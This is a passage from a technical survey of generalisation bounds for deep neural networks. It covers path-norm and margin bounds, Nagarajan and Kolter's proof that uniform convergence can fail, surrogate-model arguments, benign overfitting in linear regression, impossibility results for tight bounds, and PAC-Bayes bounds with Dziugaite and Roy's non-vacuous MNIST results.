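The path norm measures the network as a whole instead of one layer at a time. The L1 path norm is the sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the absolute value of the product of the weights along the path. The L2 version is the square root of the sum of the squared products. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes neither the function nor the path norm. A network has far too many paths to sum one by one, but for a plain ReLU network without biases, one can compute the L1 norm in a single forward pass by replacing every weight with its absolute value, feeding in an input of all ones and adding up the outputs.

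*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) shows that the path norm is never larger than the matching product of layer norms. The product can be arbitrarily large even when the path norm is zero, for instance when the large weights in one layer lead only to units whose outgoing weights are zero. The paper also extends the theory to networks with skip connections and max-pooling, which made it possible to test the bound on ordinary image networks.

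### Values on real networks

For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Gonon and colleagues calculated that the L1 path norm would have to be at most about 10 for their bound to be informative. The actual norm was 1.3 × 10^30, which made the bound on the generalisation gap in cross-entropy loss around 10^29. For the deeper ResNets, the norm exceeded the largest value a 32-bit floating-point number can hold, about 3 × 10^38. No choice of the margin γ gave an informative bound on classification error.

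The bound is so large partly because it assumes that one input can activate every path at once, and because taking absolute values stops positive and negative paths from cancelling. Removing small weights greatly reduced the path norm, to about 10^17 after 19 rounds of pruning and retraining. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate than the original. Sparse networks therefore have far smaller bounds without losing accuracy, but the bounds are still too large to be useful as guarantees.

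Some published figures look much better because they assume small norms. Pitas, Vandergheynst and Davies (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted the PAC-Bayes proof to convolutional layers and obtained a bound of order √(10^5/n) for both AlexNet and VGG-16. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, that is about 0.28 before constants. This calculation assumes that every spectral norm is about 1. Pitas and colleagues acknowledge that on real trained networks their bound is worse than one based on counting parameters.

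Some spectral-norm bounds also increase with the size of the training set while the measured error falls, according to evidence cited in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020). *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (Banerjee, Chen and Zhou, 2020) avoids the product of spectral norms by using the curvature of the loss at the trained weights and the distance of those weights from their initial values. In the paper's experiments, the bound shrank with more data and grew with the share of random labels. The paper does not try to make the bound numerically tight.

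### The distribution of margins

The smallest margin on the training set is a poor summary of the margins because it depends on a single example, which may be mislabelled or odd. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues already shows that the number of examples with small margins matters more. Suppose one of 50,000 examples has a margin of 0.01 and all the others have margins above 1. Setting γ just below 0.01 makes the complexity term 100 times larger than setting it to 1, whereas counting the one example as an error adds only 0.00002 to the bound.

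Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, used margins to predict the generalisation gap. They estimated how far each training example would have to move to cross the decision boundary and change its predicted label. They measured this distance at the input and at three hidden layers, and divided it by the spread of the activations in that layer to remove the effect of rescaling. At each of the four layers, they summarised the distances by the median, the two quartiles and two values marking the ends of the normal range. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the generalisation gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

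They trained 216 convolutional networks and 216 ResNets on CIFAR-10, and 324 ResNets on CIFAR-100, varying the width, regularisation and other settings. The table gives the adjusted R², which is the share of the variation in the gap that the formula accounts for, corrected for the formula's number of inputs.

| Inputs to the formula | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
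|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 numbers | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| All 20, without normalisation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Five numbers from the best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Best single statistic at each of the four layers | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Five numbers from the spectrally normalised output margins | 0.73 | not tested | not tested |

Using one statistic per layer instead of five made the predictions considerably less accurate in all three groups, which supports using the whole distribution. The formula also worked on networks left out of the fitting, with an R² between 0.81 and 0.96. But Jiang and colleagues had to fit it to networks whose test accuracy they already knew, so it is a statistical predictor and does not provide a guarantee. They also acknowledge that the comparison with the spectral margins is a little unfair, because the theorem behind those margins was designed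 to give an upper bound, not an estimate.

*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment. Across 100 convolutional networks that started from weights of different sizes, the area under the curve of sorted, normalised margins predicted which networks would do better on new data.

### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) try to reduce the influence of the product of spectral norms by using the structure of trained weight matrices. These matrices are often close to low rank, meaning that a few directions carry most of their effect. The bound raises the product to a smaller power, which goes to zero as the bound relies more on rank. When the power is zero, the bound requires on the order of hrL² examples for a network with L layers of width h and weight matrices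 of rank r. For ten layers of width 500 and rank 10, that is 500,000 examples, ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, before including constants and logarithms.

Nong and Ledent's bound uses sparsity instead. It combines a count of the few large weights with the norm of the many small ones. If most weights are exactly zero, the gap is at most of order √(kL/n), where k is the number of non-zero weights. A ten-layer network trained on 50,000 examples would need fewer than 5,000 non-zero weights to bring this below 1, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

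Other results improve the form of the bounds. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) replaces some linear terms with logarithmic ones. Its bound can be exponentially smaller than a spectral bound, but this comparison does not show how close it is to the real generalisation gap. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) proves that, for transformers with limited norms and ranks, the difference between the test loss and the best achievable in the class falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The bound can still be large if the norms multiplying this rate are huge.

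None of these results is a non-vacuous norm or margin bound for a standard deep network. Ledent and colleagues describe a PAC-Bayes bound based on Frobenius norms that is non-vacuous in various cases, but it covers only two-layer networks with certain smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. It also bounds the average error of networks with random weights, and versions for a single fixed network have an extra factor of the width. Ledent and colleagues, like Nong and Ledent, attribute the existing non-vacuous bounds for practical architectures to other methods, chiefly compression of the trained network and priors that depend on part of the data.

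## Proofs that some kinds of bound must fail

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, gave two reasons to doubt that better proofs could shrink the norm and margin bounds to a useful size. Their experiments showed that these bounds can get worse as the training set grows. They also proved that in some settings no bound based on uniform convergence is informative, even though the trained models generalise well.

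### Norm bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on varying numbers of images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They ran gradient descent on one example at a time and stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, which made networks trained on different amounts of data comparable. The table shows how each quantity changed with the number of training examples n.

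| Quantity | Growth with n |
|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) |
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | at least n^0.4 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | n |
| Spectral bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues | at least n^0.68 |

With ten times as much data, the test error falls by almost two thirds, while the bounds become almost five times as large. The bounds grow despite their factor of 1/√n because the weight norms in the numerator grow faster than √n.

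Several obvious repairs did not help. A larger margin threshold did not stop the growth. The distance from the initial weights also grew under a squared loss, which unlike cross-entropy does not push the weights towards infinity. Measuring distance from the centre of the region that training reaches does not fix the problem either, because networks trained on two independent samples also ended up further apart as n grew. Larger batches improved the bounds' behaviour, so the growth depends on the training settings. Older bounds based on the number of parameters are also vacuous, but they shrink as 1/√n.

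### A linear classifier that memorises noise

These experiments cover only particular norms, and someone might still find a better one. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore constructed an example in which no norm can help.

Each input has a signal part x₁ with a few coordinates and a noise part x₂ with D coordinates, where D is much larger than n. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal x₁ is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. Each coordinate of x₂ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so x₂ has squared length of about 32.

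The classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w₁, x₁⟩ + ⟨w₂, x₂⟩. Its weights start at zero and take one gradient step, with a learning rate of 1, to increase y times the output on every training example. The gradient for one example is y times its input, so the step gives

w₁ = Σ yᵢ(2yᵢu) = 2nu

w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ

The first part points exactly along the signal. The second is the sum of all the noise in the training set, with signs given by the labels.

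In this example, n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. A prediction is correct when the output has the same sign as y. We compare three cases.

1. On a new example, the signal contributes ⟨2nu, 2u⟩ = 4n/n = 4. The new noise is independent of w₂, so it contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1. The classifier is wrong only when this amount falls below −4, about once in 25,000 examples.
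2. On a training example, the signal again contributes 4. But w₂ contains this example's own noise, which adds its squared length of 32. The total is about 36, give or take 1.
3. Now reverse the noise of that training example, replacing x₂ with −x₂, and keep the signal and the label. The total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, and the prediction is wrong.

The classifier therefore labels every example in its training set S correctly and every example in the noise-reversed set S′ incorrectly. Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so S′ is as probable a training set as S. S′ is unusual only in relation to the classifier trained on S.

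### What the theorem rules out

A bound need only cover the linear classifiers that training produces, and Nagarajan and Kolter account for this. They allow the theorist to discard any collection of training sets with total probability up to δ. The model class then contains only the models that the algorithm outputs on the remaining training sets. The uniform convergence bound is the largest absolute difference between test error and training error for any model in this class on any remaining training set. This is the smallest value that uniform convergence can give, because a bound over fewer models would not cover the algorithm's output with probability 1 − δ.

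They prove that for δ up to 1/4 and large enough D, the true generalisation gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, while this smallest possible bound is at least 1 − ε. D has to be of order n ln(n/δ) or n ln(1/ε), whichever is larger.

The proof has to show that discarding the troublesome reversed sets does not avoid the problem. The discarded training sets can have a total probability of at most δ. Reversal does not change probabilities, so the sets whose reversals are discarded also have a total probability of at most δ. If δ is at most 1/4, the training sets that remain along with their reversals have a total probability of at least 1/2. Let S be one of these on which the classifier behaves as described above. The class contains the classifier trained on S, and the reversed set S′ also remains. This classifier has a test error of at most ε and an error of 1 on S′, so the two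 errors differ by at least 1 − ε. Discarding fails because each classifier has its own bad training set, but uniform convergence allows only one collection of exceptions for all classifiers.

The earlier norm bound for linear classifiers illustrates the result. Here the weights have length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margins are above 32. The complexity term 2MB/(γ√n) is then about 2.1, and it stays there as n grows, provided D grows in proportion.

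In the random-label experiments, a class-wide bound was large because the same architecture could also produce bad models. In the linear example, however, the bound is vacuous even when every model in the class has a test error of at most ε.

The theorem is compatible with the classical result that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, that result is about whole learning problems, and uniform convergence may still fail to explain why a particular algorithm works on a particular distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence would work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

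### Two hyperspheres and a ReLU network

Nagarajan and Kolter's next experiment has none of the pure-noise coordinates that make the linear example look contrived. The inputs lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, both centred at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.1. Each point's label is the sphere it lies on. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on n points, with n ranging from 4,096 to 65,536, until 99% of the points had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

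To build the bad training set, they moved each training point straight in or out onto the other sphere and switched its label. Since points are uniformly distributed on both spheres, the new set has the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in the new set, even when the set contained about 60,000 points.

Pictures of the decision boundary show why. Near a fresh random point, the boundary usually runs between the spheres, as it should, but near a training point it bulges so far that the network gives the matching point on the other sphere the same label. The network's errors are confined to small regions beside its training points, where new data almost never fall.

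The rest of the argument is the same as in the linear case, except that the complete misclassification of the bad set is observed in trained networks rather than proved, because nobody can write down a formula for their weights. Nagarajan and Kolter do give a full proof for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and fixed hidden weights.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that this happens in deep networks generally. Gradient descent would find a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale, which is why the network generalises, but that has tiny fluctuations around the training data, which make uniform convergence fail. The evidence is suggestive at best, because their example of two spheres is much simpler than photographs and no one has proved that an ordinary image network has a bad training set of this kind.

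### One-sided and PAC-Bayes bounds

In both examples, the model does badly on the altered training set and well on new data. This discrepancy is harmless, because a guarantee only needs to exclude the opposite case. The theorem does not rule out a bound that limits only how far test error can exceed training error. In the linear example, such a bound could even be tiny, because every model in the restricted class has a test error of at most ε. But this argument requires already knowing that the test errors are small.

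Existing proof techniques limit the difference between test and training error in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make them purely one-sided. For example, the prior-weighted (Occam) bound limits only test error minus training error as stated, but Hoeffding's inequality also holds in the other direction, so the same penalty limits both once ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ). On the reversed training set, the classifier's error exceeds its test error by at least 1 − ε, so the penalty must be at least that large for most of the classifiers that training produces. No code fixed in advance can therefore describe these classifiers in fewer than about three bits per training example.

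PAC-Bayes bounds usually come in a one-sided form as well. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the one-sided forms are also at least as large as the two-sided bound, and so are nearly vacuous in their examples. The same is true of bounds that assign a different value to each model.

Bounds on a modified model can still be small. Setting w₂ to zero in the linear example leaves a classifier with only a few weights, a small test error and a non-vacuous bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this does not fully explain why the original classifier generalises, and that no uniform convergence bound can extend the guarantee to the original.

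### Bounding a nearby model

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the negative result but argue that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They introduce a second model Q, the surrogate, which resembles the trained model h but keeps less information about the training set. The generalisation gap of h then splits into three parts:

R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(h)]

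Uniform convergence only has to handle the middle part, which is the surrogate's own gap. Other methods have to handle the first part, which compares the two models' test errors, and the last, which compares their training errors. A good surrogate is somewhat less accurate than h on the training set but has a much smaller gap. A surrogate is useless if it keeps everything, because it is then h itself, or if it keeps nothing about the data, because the equation then reduces to a tautology.

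In one of their examples, a learner must label strings of 2d bits by whether more than half of the bits are ones. It labels every string correctly except those made by flipping every bit of a training string. Such strings are rare, so with n training strings the test error is at most n/2^(2d). But flipping every training string and its label gives a dataset with the same distribution as the training set, and the learner gets all of it wrong unless two training strings happen to be opposites. Uniform convergence therefore fails, as it does for the spheres.

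The surrogate forgets the first k bits of every training string. It fills them in at random, again and again, and averages the resulting predictions. A random filling matches the forgotten bits with a probability of only 2^(−k), so the surrogate is almost never wrong on the flipped strings. Negrea and colleagues derive the following limit on the expected gap of the original learner:

(n − 1)/2^(2d) + 2√(ln 2) × √n × √((2d − k)n + 1) / 2^k

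For strings of 100 bits, 50,000 examples and k = 30, this is about 0.00065. The learner is artificial because the correct rule is built into it, but this case shows that discarding a few bits per example can turn a vacuous bound into a very tight one.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) turns the same idea into a practical method. It starts from a surrogate model that already has a tight guarantee and adds a limit on how far the surrogate's test error can differ from the original model's. For classification, the original model's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate at which the two disagree, which can be measured without labels. The method changes neither the original model nor its training. The bound is a guarantee for the original model, but how much it explains depends on why the surrogate generalises and why the two models agree.

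### Benign overfitting in linear regression

Linear regression is the best-understood case of a model that fits noise exactly and still predicts well. Suppose the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². Even a perfect model then has an expected squared error of σ² on new data. When there are more input coordinates than examples, gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest-norm solution, which fits the noisy labels exactly.

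A numerical example shows how that can be harmless. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, and the inputs vary in 10 strong directions with variance 1 each and in a million weak directions with variance one millionth each. In the weak directions alone, each input has a squared length of about 1, and two different inputs are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of typically 0.001 in magnitude.

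The solution can fit the noise zᵢ in one label by adding roughly zᵢ times the weak part of that example's input to the weights. This changes the prediction for that example by zᵢ, but for a new input by only about 0.001 zᵢ. The 10,000 changes have random signs, so their sum shifts a new prediction by about 0.001 × √10,000 × σ = 0.1σ, which raises the expected squared error by only about 1% of σ².

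Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler worked out the general conditions in 2019. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances in the different directions. The number of strong directions, k*, is the smallest k for which the sum of all later variances is at least a constant times n times λ₍k+1₎. The effective number of weak directions is

R* = (sum of the weak variances)² / (sum of their squares)

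which is simply their number if they are all equal. Memorised noise adds an error of at most order σ²(k*/n + n/R*). In the example, k*/n is 0.001 and n/R* is 0.01.

Overfitting is therefore harmless when there are far fewer strong directions than examples and far more weak directions than examples. Negrea and colleagues report that the ratio of strong directions to examples and the ratio of examples to weak directions must both go to zero if the test error is to approach σ². These conditions are sufficient if the total variance divided by the largest variance is also small compared to n. With only 20,000 weak directions in the example, n/R* would be 0.5, and fitting the noise would raise the test error substantially.

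Uniform convergence fails here as well. The training error is zero and the test error approaches σ², so the true gap approaches σ². Negrea and colleagues prove that a uniform bound on the gap cannot converge to 1.5σ² or less as n grows, even if it only has to hold for a set of training samples with probability slightly above two thirds. Their surrogate for this problem is the smallest-norm solution trained on the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Under the conditions above, the uniform gap of these surrogates does shrink to zero, so uniform convergence explains part of the result. The rest comes from the structure of the memorised noise, which is handled by a direct calculation. The surrogate never becomes equivalent to the real solution, because their training errors differ by about σ².

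*Uniform convergence of interpolators* (2021), by Frederic Koehler and colleagues, also deals with linear regression but defends uniform convergence in a different way. Its guarantee relates training and test error only for models that fit the training set exactly. This avoids the problem of the reversed training set, because the classifier trained on S gets everything in S′ wrong, so a guarantee about models that fit S′ does not cover it. This kind of guarantee can be informative where the usual two-sided one is not. However, it requires zero training error, and a proof for linear regression does not automatically carry over to deep networks.

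*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* makes a similar point about the work on overparameterised models in general, noting that the positive results require either a surrogate or a restricted problem.

Bartlett and Long proved in 2021 that, for smallest-norm regression, a bound that depends only on the fitted model, the number of examples and the permitted chance of failure must sometimes be very loose, even when the fitted model is nearly as good as possible. This is because the same weights can predict well on one distribution and badly on another.

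### Bounds that would be tight everywhere

These results concern linear models and a few special networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) asked more generally whether any bound computed from a trained model and its training set can be close to the true test error, with high probability, for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They call such a bound uniformly tight.

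They focus on distributions where some function in the model class labels the data without error. Here, a uniformly tight bound exists exactly when some estimator takes the trained model and the training set and returns a number close to the test error. They can therefore rule out uniformly tight bounds by showing that no such estimator exists.

Their definition of overparameterised requires a collection of distributions so varied that no algorithm can learn all of them from n examples. It is not based on the number of weights. A class with VC dimension d qualifies if n is at most d/2.

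Suppose the hypothesis class can label 10,000 photographs in every possible way with two labels. The true labelling is random, and the training set is 5,000 random draws from the photographs. One algorithm ignores the data and always outputs the same labelling, which by luck is the true one, so its test error is 0. A second algorithm outputs a random labelling that agrees with the training set. It guesses on every photograph outside the training set, at least half of the 10,000, so its test error is typically 25% or more.

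In both cases, the estimator receives a random training set and a random labelling that agrees with it. These inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so the estimator's answers do too. The answers therefore cannot usually be close to 0 and also usually be close to 25%. In at least one case, the estimator is wrong by about 12.5 percentage points or more at least half the time. For general d and n, the corresponding figure is about (d − n)/4d.

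Gastpar and colleagues argue that this covers VC, Rademacher and norm bounds, many flatness measures and some compression bounds, because none of them makes the necessary assumptions about the data or the algorithm. They acknowledge that others may classify the bounds differently.

The theorem's practical importance is debatable. The photographs can be natural, but their labels are arbitrary, and nobody needs a bound that is tight for arbitrary labels. A small valid bound is also automatically tight, because if it limits the test error to 5%, the true error is between 0 and 5%. The theorem means that a valid bound must be large in many cases where the model is good, but those may not be the cases people care about.

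### Adding the algorithm

Nobody trains networks with an algorithm that ignores the data, so Gastpar and colleagues next let the bound depend on the algorithm too, by giving the estimator a complete description of it along with the training set. This helps in some cases. For example, if an algorithm always outputs the same model, the training error is an excellent estimate of the test error.

For algorithms that learn something, they find a trade-off. Their main example uses parity functions, which pick some of the d input bits and output whether the number of ones among them is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose an algorithm has a preferred set of 2ⁿ parity functions, and outputs one of them whenever one fits the n training examples. If n is smaller than d, parity functions outside the preferred set can fit the same examples. The test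 error is 0 if the true function is the one the algorithm picked, and 50% if it is one of those outside the set. The algorithm, the training set and the trained model are the same in both cases, so an estimator that uses only these must give the same estimate for both.

For every such algorithm and any estimator, there is some distribution on which, more than 14% of the time, the estimator misses the test error by at least 25 percentage points. The figure is 32% if the algorithm is deterministic and has at least six examples. The result is stronger for a version with 11 labels, where an estimator comes within about 45 percentage points of the true error at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for flipping a coin between the two possible error rates.

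An algorithm must favour some functions over others to learn from few examples. But when a favoured function fits the data, the fit does not show whether this bias was right. The parity example applies to at least some neural networks, since simple networks can represent parity functions and gradient descent can learn some of them with suitable architectures. It gives little information about tasks where the network's bias suits the data.

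### Stable algorithms

The sequel, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), averages over a fixed family of distributions instead of requiring success on every distribution. This makes negative results harder to prove, but the paper still proves some. When the VC dimension d is large and the number of examples n is at most about √d, there is a set of functions such that, for any algorithm that always fits the data with a member of this set, every estimate of its error is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 1/6. A similar result holds for algorithms that favour any set of about 2ⁿ nearly uncorrelated functions, such as parity functions. The case where n is well above √d but well below d is still open.

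A tight bound does exist if the algorithm's loss is sufficiently stable when one removes several training examples at once. One can retrain the model without a batch of examples and measure its error on that batch. If removing the batch hardly changes the test error, this measurement is also a good estimate for the original model. Like any held-out test, this method estimates the error but does not explain it.

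The sequel also shows that tight bounds exist if and only if the test error has low variance once the training set is known, a condition that *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) restates. Here the distribution is drawn at random from the family, and the variance measures how uncertain the test error remains given the training set. In the parity example, the test error can still be either 0 or 50% given the data. If both are equally likely, the standard deviation is 25 percentage points, and no formula can remove it.

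*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls stability probably the only widely used technique for proving generalisation bounds other than uniform convergence. But uniform stability gives no useful guarantee for networks that can fit random labels. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) warns that the usual stability bounds can be vacuous for the large, interpolating models whose generalisation needs explaining. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) obtains stability for deep networks that fit the data with the smallest possible norm, but its guarantees depend on part of the network already being stable.

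### What a bound has to use

This whole line of theory has arguably failed, first on random labels and then on Nagarajan and Kolter's examples. As recently as 2026, *Bound to Disagree* described bounds for deep learning as typically vacuous, impossible to compute or restricted to particular kinds of model.

These proofs rule out only some kinds of bound. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem covers specific constructions and two-sided bounds, and the theorems of Gastpar and colleagues cover bounds that would have to be tight across many distributions. Gastpar and colleagues recommend two kinds of assumption that would allow tight bounds. The first specifies the distributions for which a bound is meant to be tight, which excludes arbitrary labels. The second restricts the algorithm in a way that prevents the trade-off, but the algorithm then cannot learn certain sets of functions.

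The class of models can also depend on the training set. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) reviews bounds that cover only the weights an algorithm visits during training. Some of these bounds are non-vacuous. If the weights come from a single training run, the reversed-set argument does not apply directly, because training on S′ would not visit the classifier that came from S. The theorist then has to account for the weights' dependence on the data in some other way.

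A successful bound for deep networks therefore needs information about how the labels relate to the inputs, or about how the algorithm behaves on such data. The architecture and the size of the weights are not enough. The bound must also handle details the network memorises about individual training examples, which barely affect new predictions but can make a uniform bound vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that bounds for compressed or randomly perturbed networks may be smaller because compression and noise erase these details.

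## PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound guarantees an upper limit on the average test error of a randomly perturbed network. Training produces a probability distribution Q over weights, and the network draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction. The limit is the average training error plus a term that grows with the KL divergence of Q from a prior P, a distribution over weights fixed before anyone looks at the data.

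Researchers call Q the posterior, but it can be any distribution and need not come from Bayes' rule. The prior P is a reference point, and *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) notes that no likelihood connects it to Q.

### The theorem and its proof

Write R(Q) and R̂(Q) for the average test error and training error of networks drawn from Q. David McAllester published the classic theorem in 1999, and Andreas Maurer later improved its dependence on n. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, give it in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

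R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

Because this holds for all Q at once, one can choose Q after seeing the data, even by minimising the bound itself.

If Q is the prior restricted to a region that holds a fraction p of the prior's probability, the KL divergence is ln(1/p), however many weights the network has. For Gaussian distributions with independent weights, the divergence is a sum over the weights. A weight whose distribution matches the prior adds nothing. Moving its mean by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 nats, and narrowing its standard deviation to a thousandth of the prior's adds 6.4 nats. The bound is therefore small if most weights can vary almost as widely as under the prior without harming the predictions, which is why many researchers read the KL term as a measure of flatness.

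The proof starts with a change of measure. For any function f of the weights,

(average of f under Q) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of e^f under P )

This follows from rewriting the average under P as an average under Q and using the concavity of the logarithm. If e^f has a small average under the prior P, f can have a large average under Q only if Q is far from P.

The next step shows that training and test error are close under the prior. Let kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the KL divergence between two coins that come up "wrong" with probabilities q and p. Choose f(w) = n kl(R̂(w)‖R(w)). For any fixed weights w, the training mistakes behave like independent coin flips, and the average of e^f over training sets is at most 2√n. P does not depend on the training set, so this is still true after averaging over w drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the prior average of e^f is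 at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting this into the change of measure and using the convexity of kl gives

kl( R̂(Q)‖R(Q) ) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

This version of the bound is due to John Langford and Matthias Seeger, with Maurer's constant. The square-root form follows from this version because kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)². The proof has to bound only one random quantity, an average under the prior, so it needs no union bound over the possible choices of Q.

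The prior-weighted (Occam) bound for a single model is a special case of the PAC-Bayes bound. If the prior gives model h the probability P(h) and Q puts all its probability on h, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)). The PAC-Bayes bound then becomes the Occam bound with an extra ln(2√n) in the numerator, which is about 6.1 for 50,000 examples. Under a continuous prior, any single setting of the weights has probability zero, so the divergence is infinite if Q is concentrated on one setting. Q therefore has to be spread out, and the guarantee applies to a randomised network whose weights are drawn from Q.

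### The first non-vacuous bounds for large networks

Langford and Rich Caruana computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks in 2001, but those networks had two hidden units and were trained on a few hundred examples. Langford and Caruana varied each weight separately to see how far it could move before the training error rose noticeably. This does not work in a large network, where a single weight often has almost no effect. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy instead used gradient descent to minimise the bound directly.

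Dziugaite and Roy (2017) took 55,000 MNIST digits and grouped them into two classes (0 to 4 and 5 to 9), so random guessing gives 50% error. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers in the ordinary way until the training error was 0.2% or less.

Dziugaite and Roy then replaced each trained network with a Gaussian distribution Q with a separate mean and variance for each weight. They initialised the means at the trained weights. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights, which do not depend on the data, with one variance λ for all weights. After training, they chose λ from a grid fixed in advance. A union bound over the grid accounts for this choice and adds only about a dozen nats.

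At each of 200,000 steps, they drew weights from Q, computed a smooth substitute for the training error, added the square-root term of the bound, and adjusted the centres, the variances and λ to lower the total. They then estimated the training error of Q from 150,000 draws and computed the bound from the tighter kl version. Each bound holds with probability at least 96.5%.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, original network | Test error, randomised network | KL divergence (nats) | Bound |
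|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135% |

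In the first row, the KL divergence and the small logarithmic terms add up to about 0.094 per training example. The randomised network's training error is 2.8%, so the bound on its test error is 16.1%, the largest p with kl(0.028‖p) ≤ 0.094. The square-root form would give 24.5%. The KL divergence of 5,144 nats is about 0.01 nats per weight, so most weights could stay nearly as uncertain as they were under the prior.

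To Dziugaite and Roy's knowledge, these were the first non-vacuous bounds computed for trained networks with many more weights than training examples. The best known upper limits on the VC dimension of the same networks range from 26 million to 187 million. They also tried a path-norm bound on a version of the one-layer network with initial weights 400 times smaller than usual, and it became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. The PAC-Bayes bound depends on the labels, unlike measures of the whole class of networks such as VC dimension. With random labels, the KL divergence was 39 times as large and the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

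The bounds are still about five to six times the true error of the randomised networks. They also do not rank the networks well. The three-layer network had the lowest test error and the second-highest bound on true labels, although the differences in test error are small.

Minimising the bound changes the weights, so the result might not apply to the network that ordinary training found. To check this, Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 samples from each Q trained on true labels and measured their distance from its centre, relative to the variances. No sample was closer to the centre than the original trained weights, so the original network lies well inside the region that the bound covers. The result shows that a large region of good networks surrounds the trained one, but does not explain why gradient descent ends up in such a region.

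### Priors that have seen data

A network with random weights predicts no better than chance, so Q has to move away from a prior centred on those weights, which makes the KL term large. A better prior would already favour networks that predict well. The theorem allows the prior to depend on the data distribution D, but not on the examples used to evaluate the bound. But D is unknown, and the sample is the only information about it.

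Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, showed that one can choose the prior from the whole training set if no single example influences it much. A random procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. For a prior P(S) chosen from the training set S in this way,

kl( R̂(Q)‖R(Q) ) ≤ (KL(Q‖P(S)) + ln(4√n/δ)) / n + ε²/2 + ε√( ln(4/δ) / 2n )

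The last two terms correct for reusing the data, and they added only about one percentage point in Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST experiment. On the full ten-class task, randomised networks with test errors of 12%, 7% and 6% had bounds of 21%, 35% and 65%. The bound became looser as the networks became more accurate. It also assumes that the noisy gradient descent used to choose the prior had nearly converged to its limiting distribution, which Dziugaite and Roy could not check.

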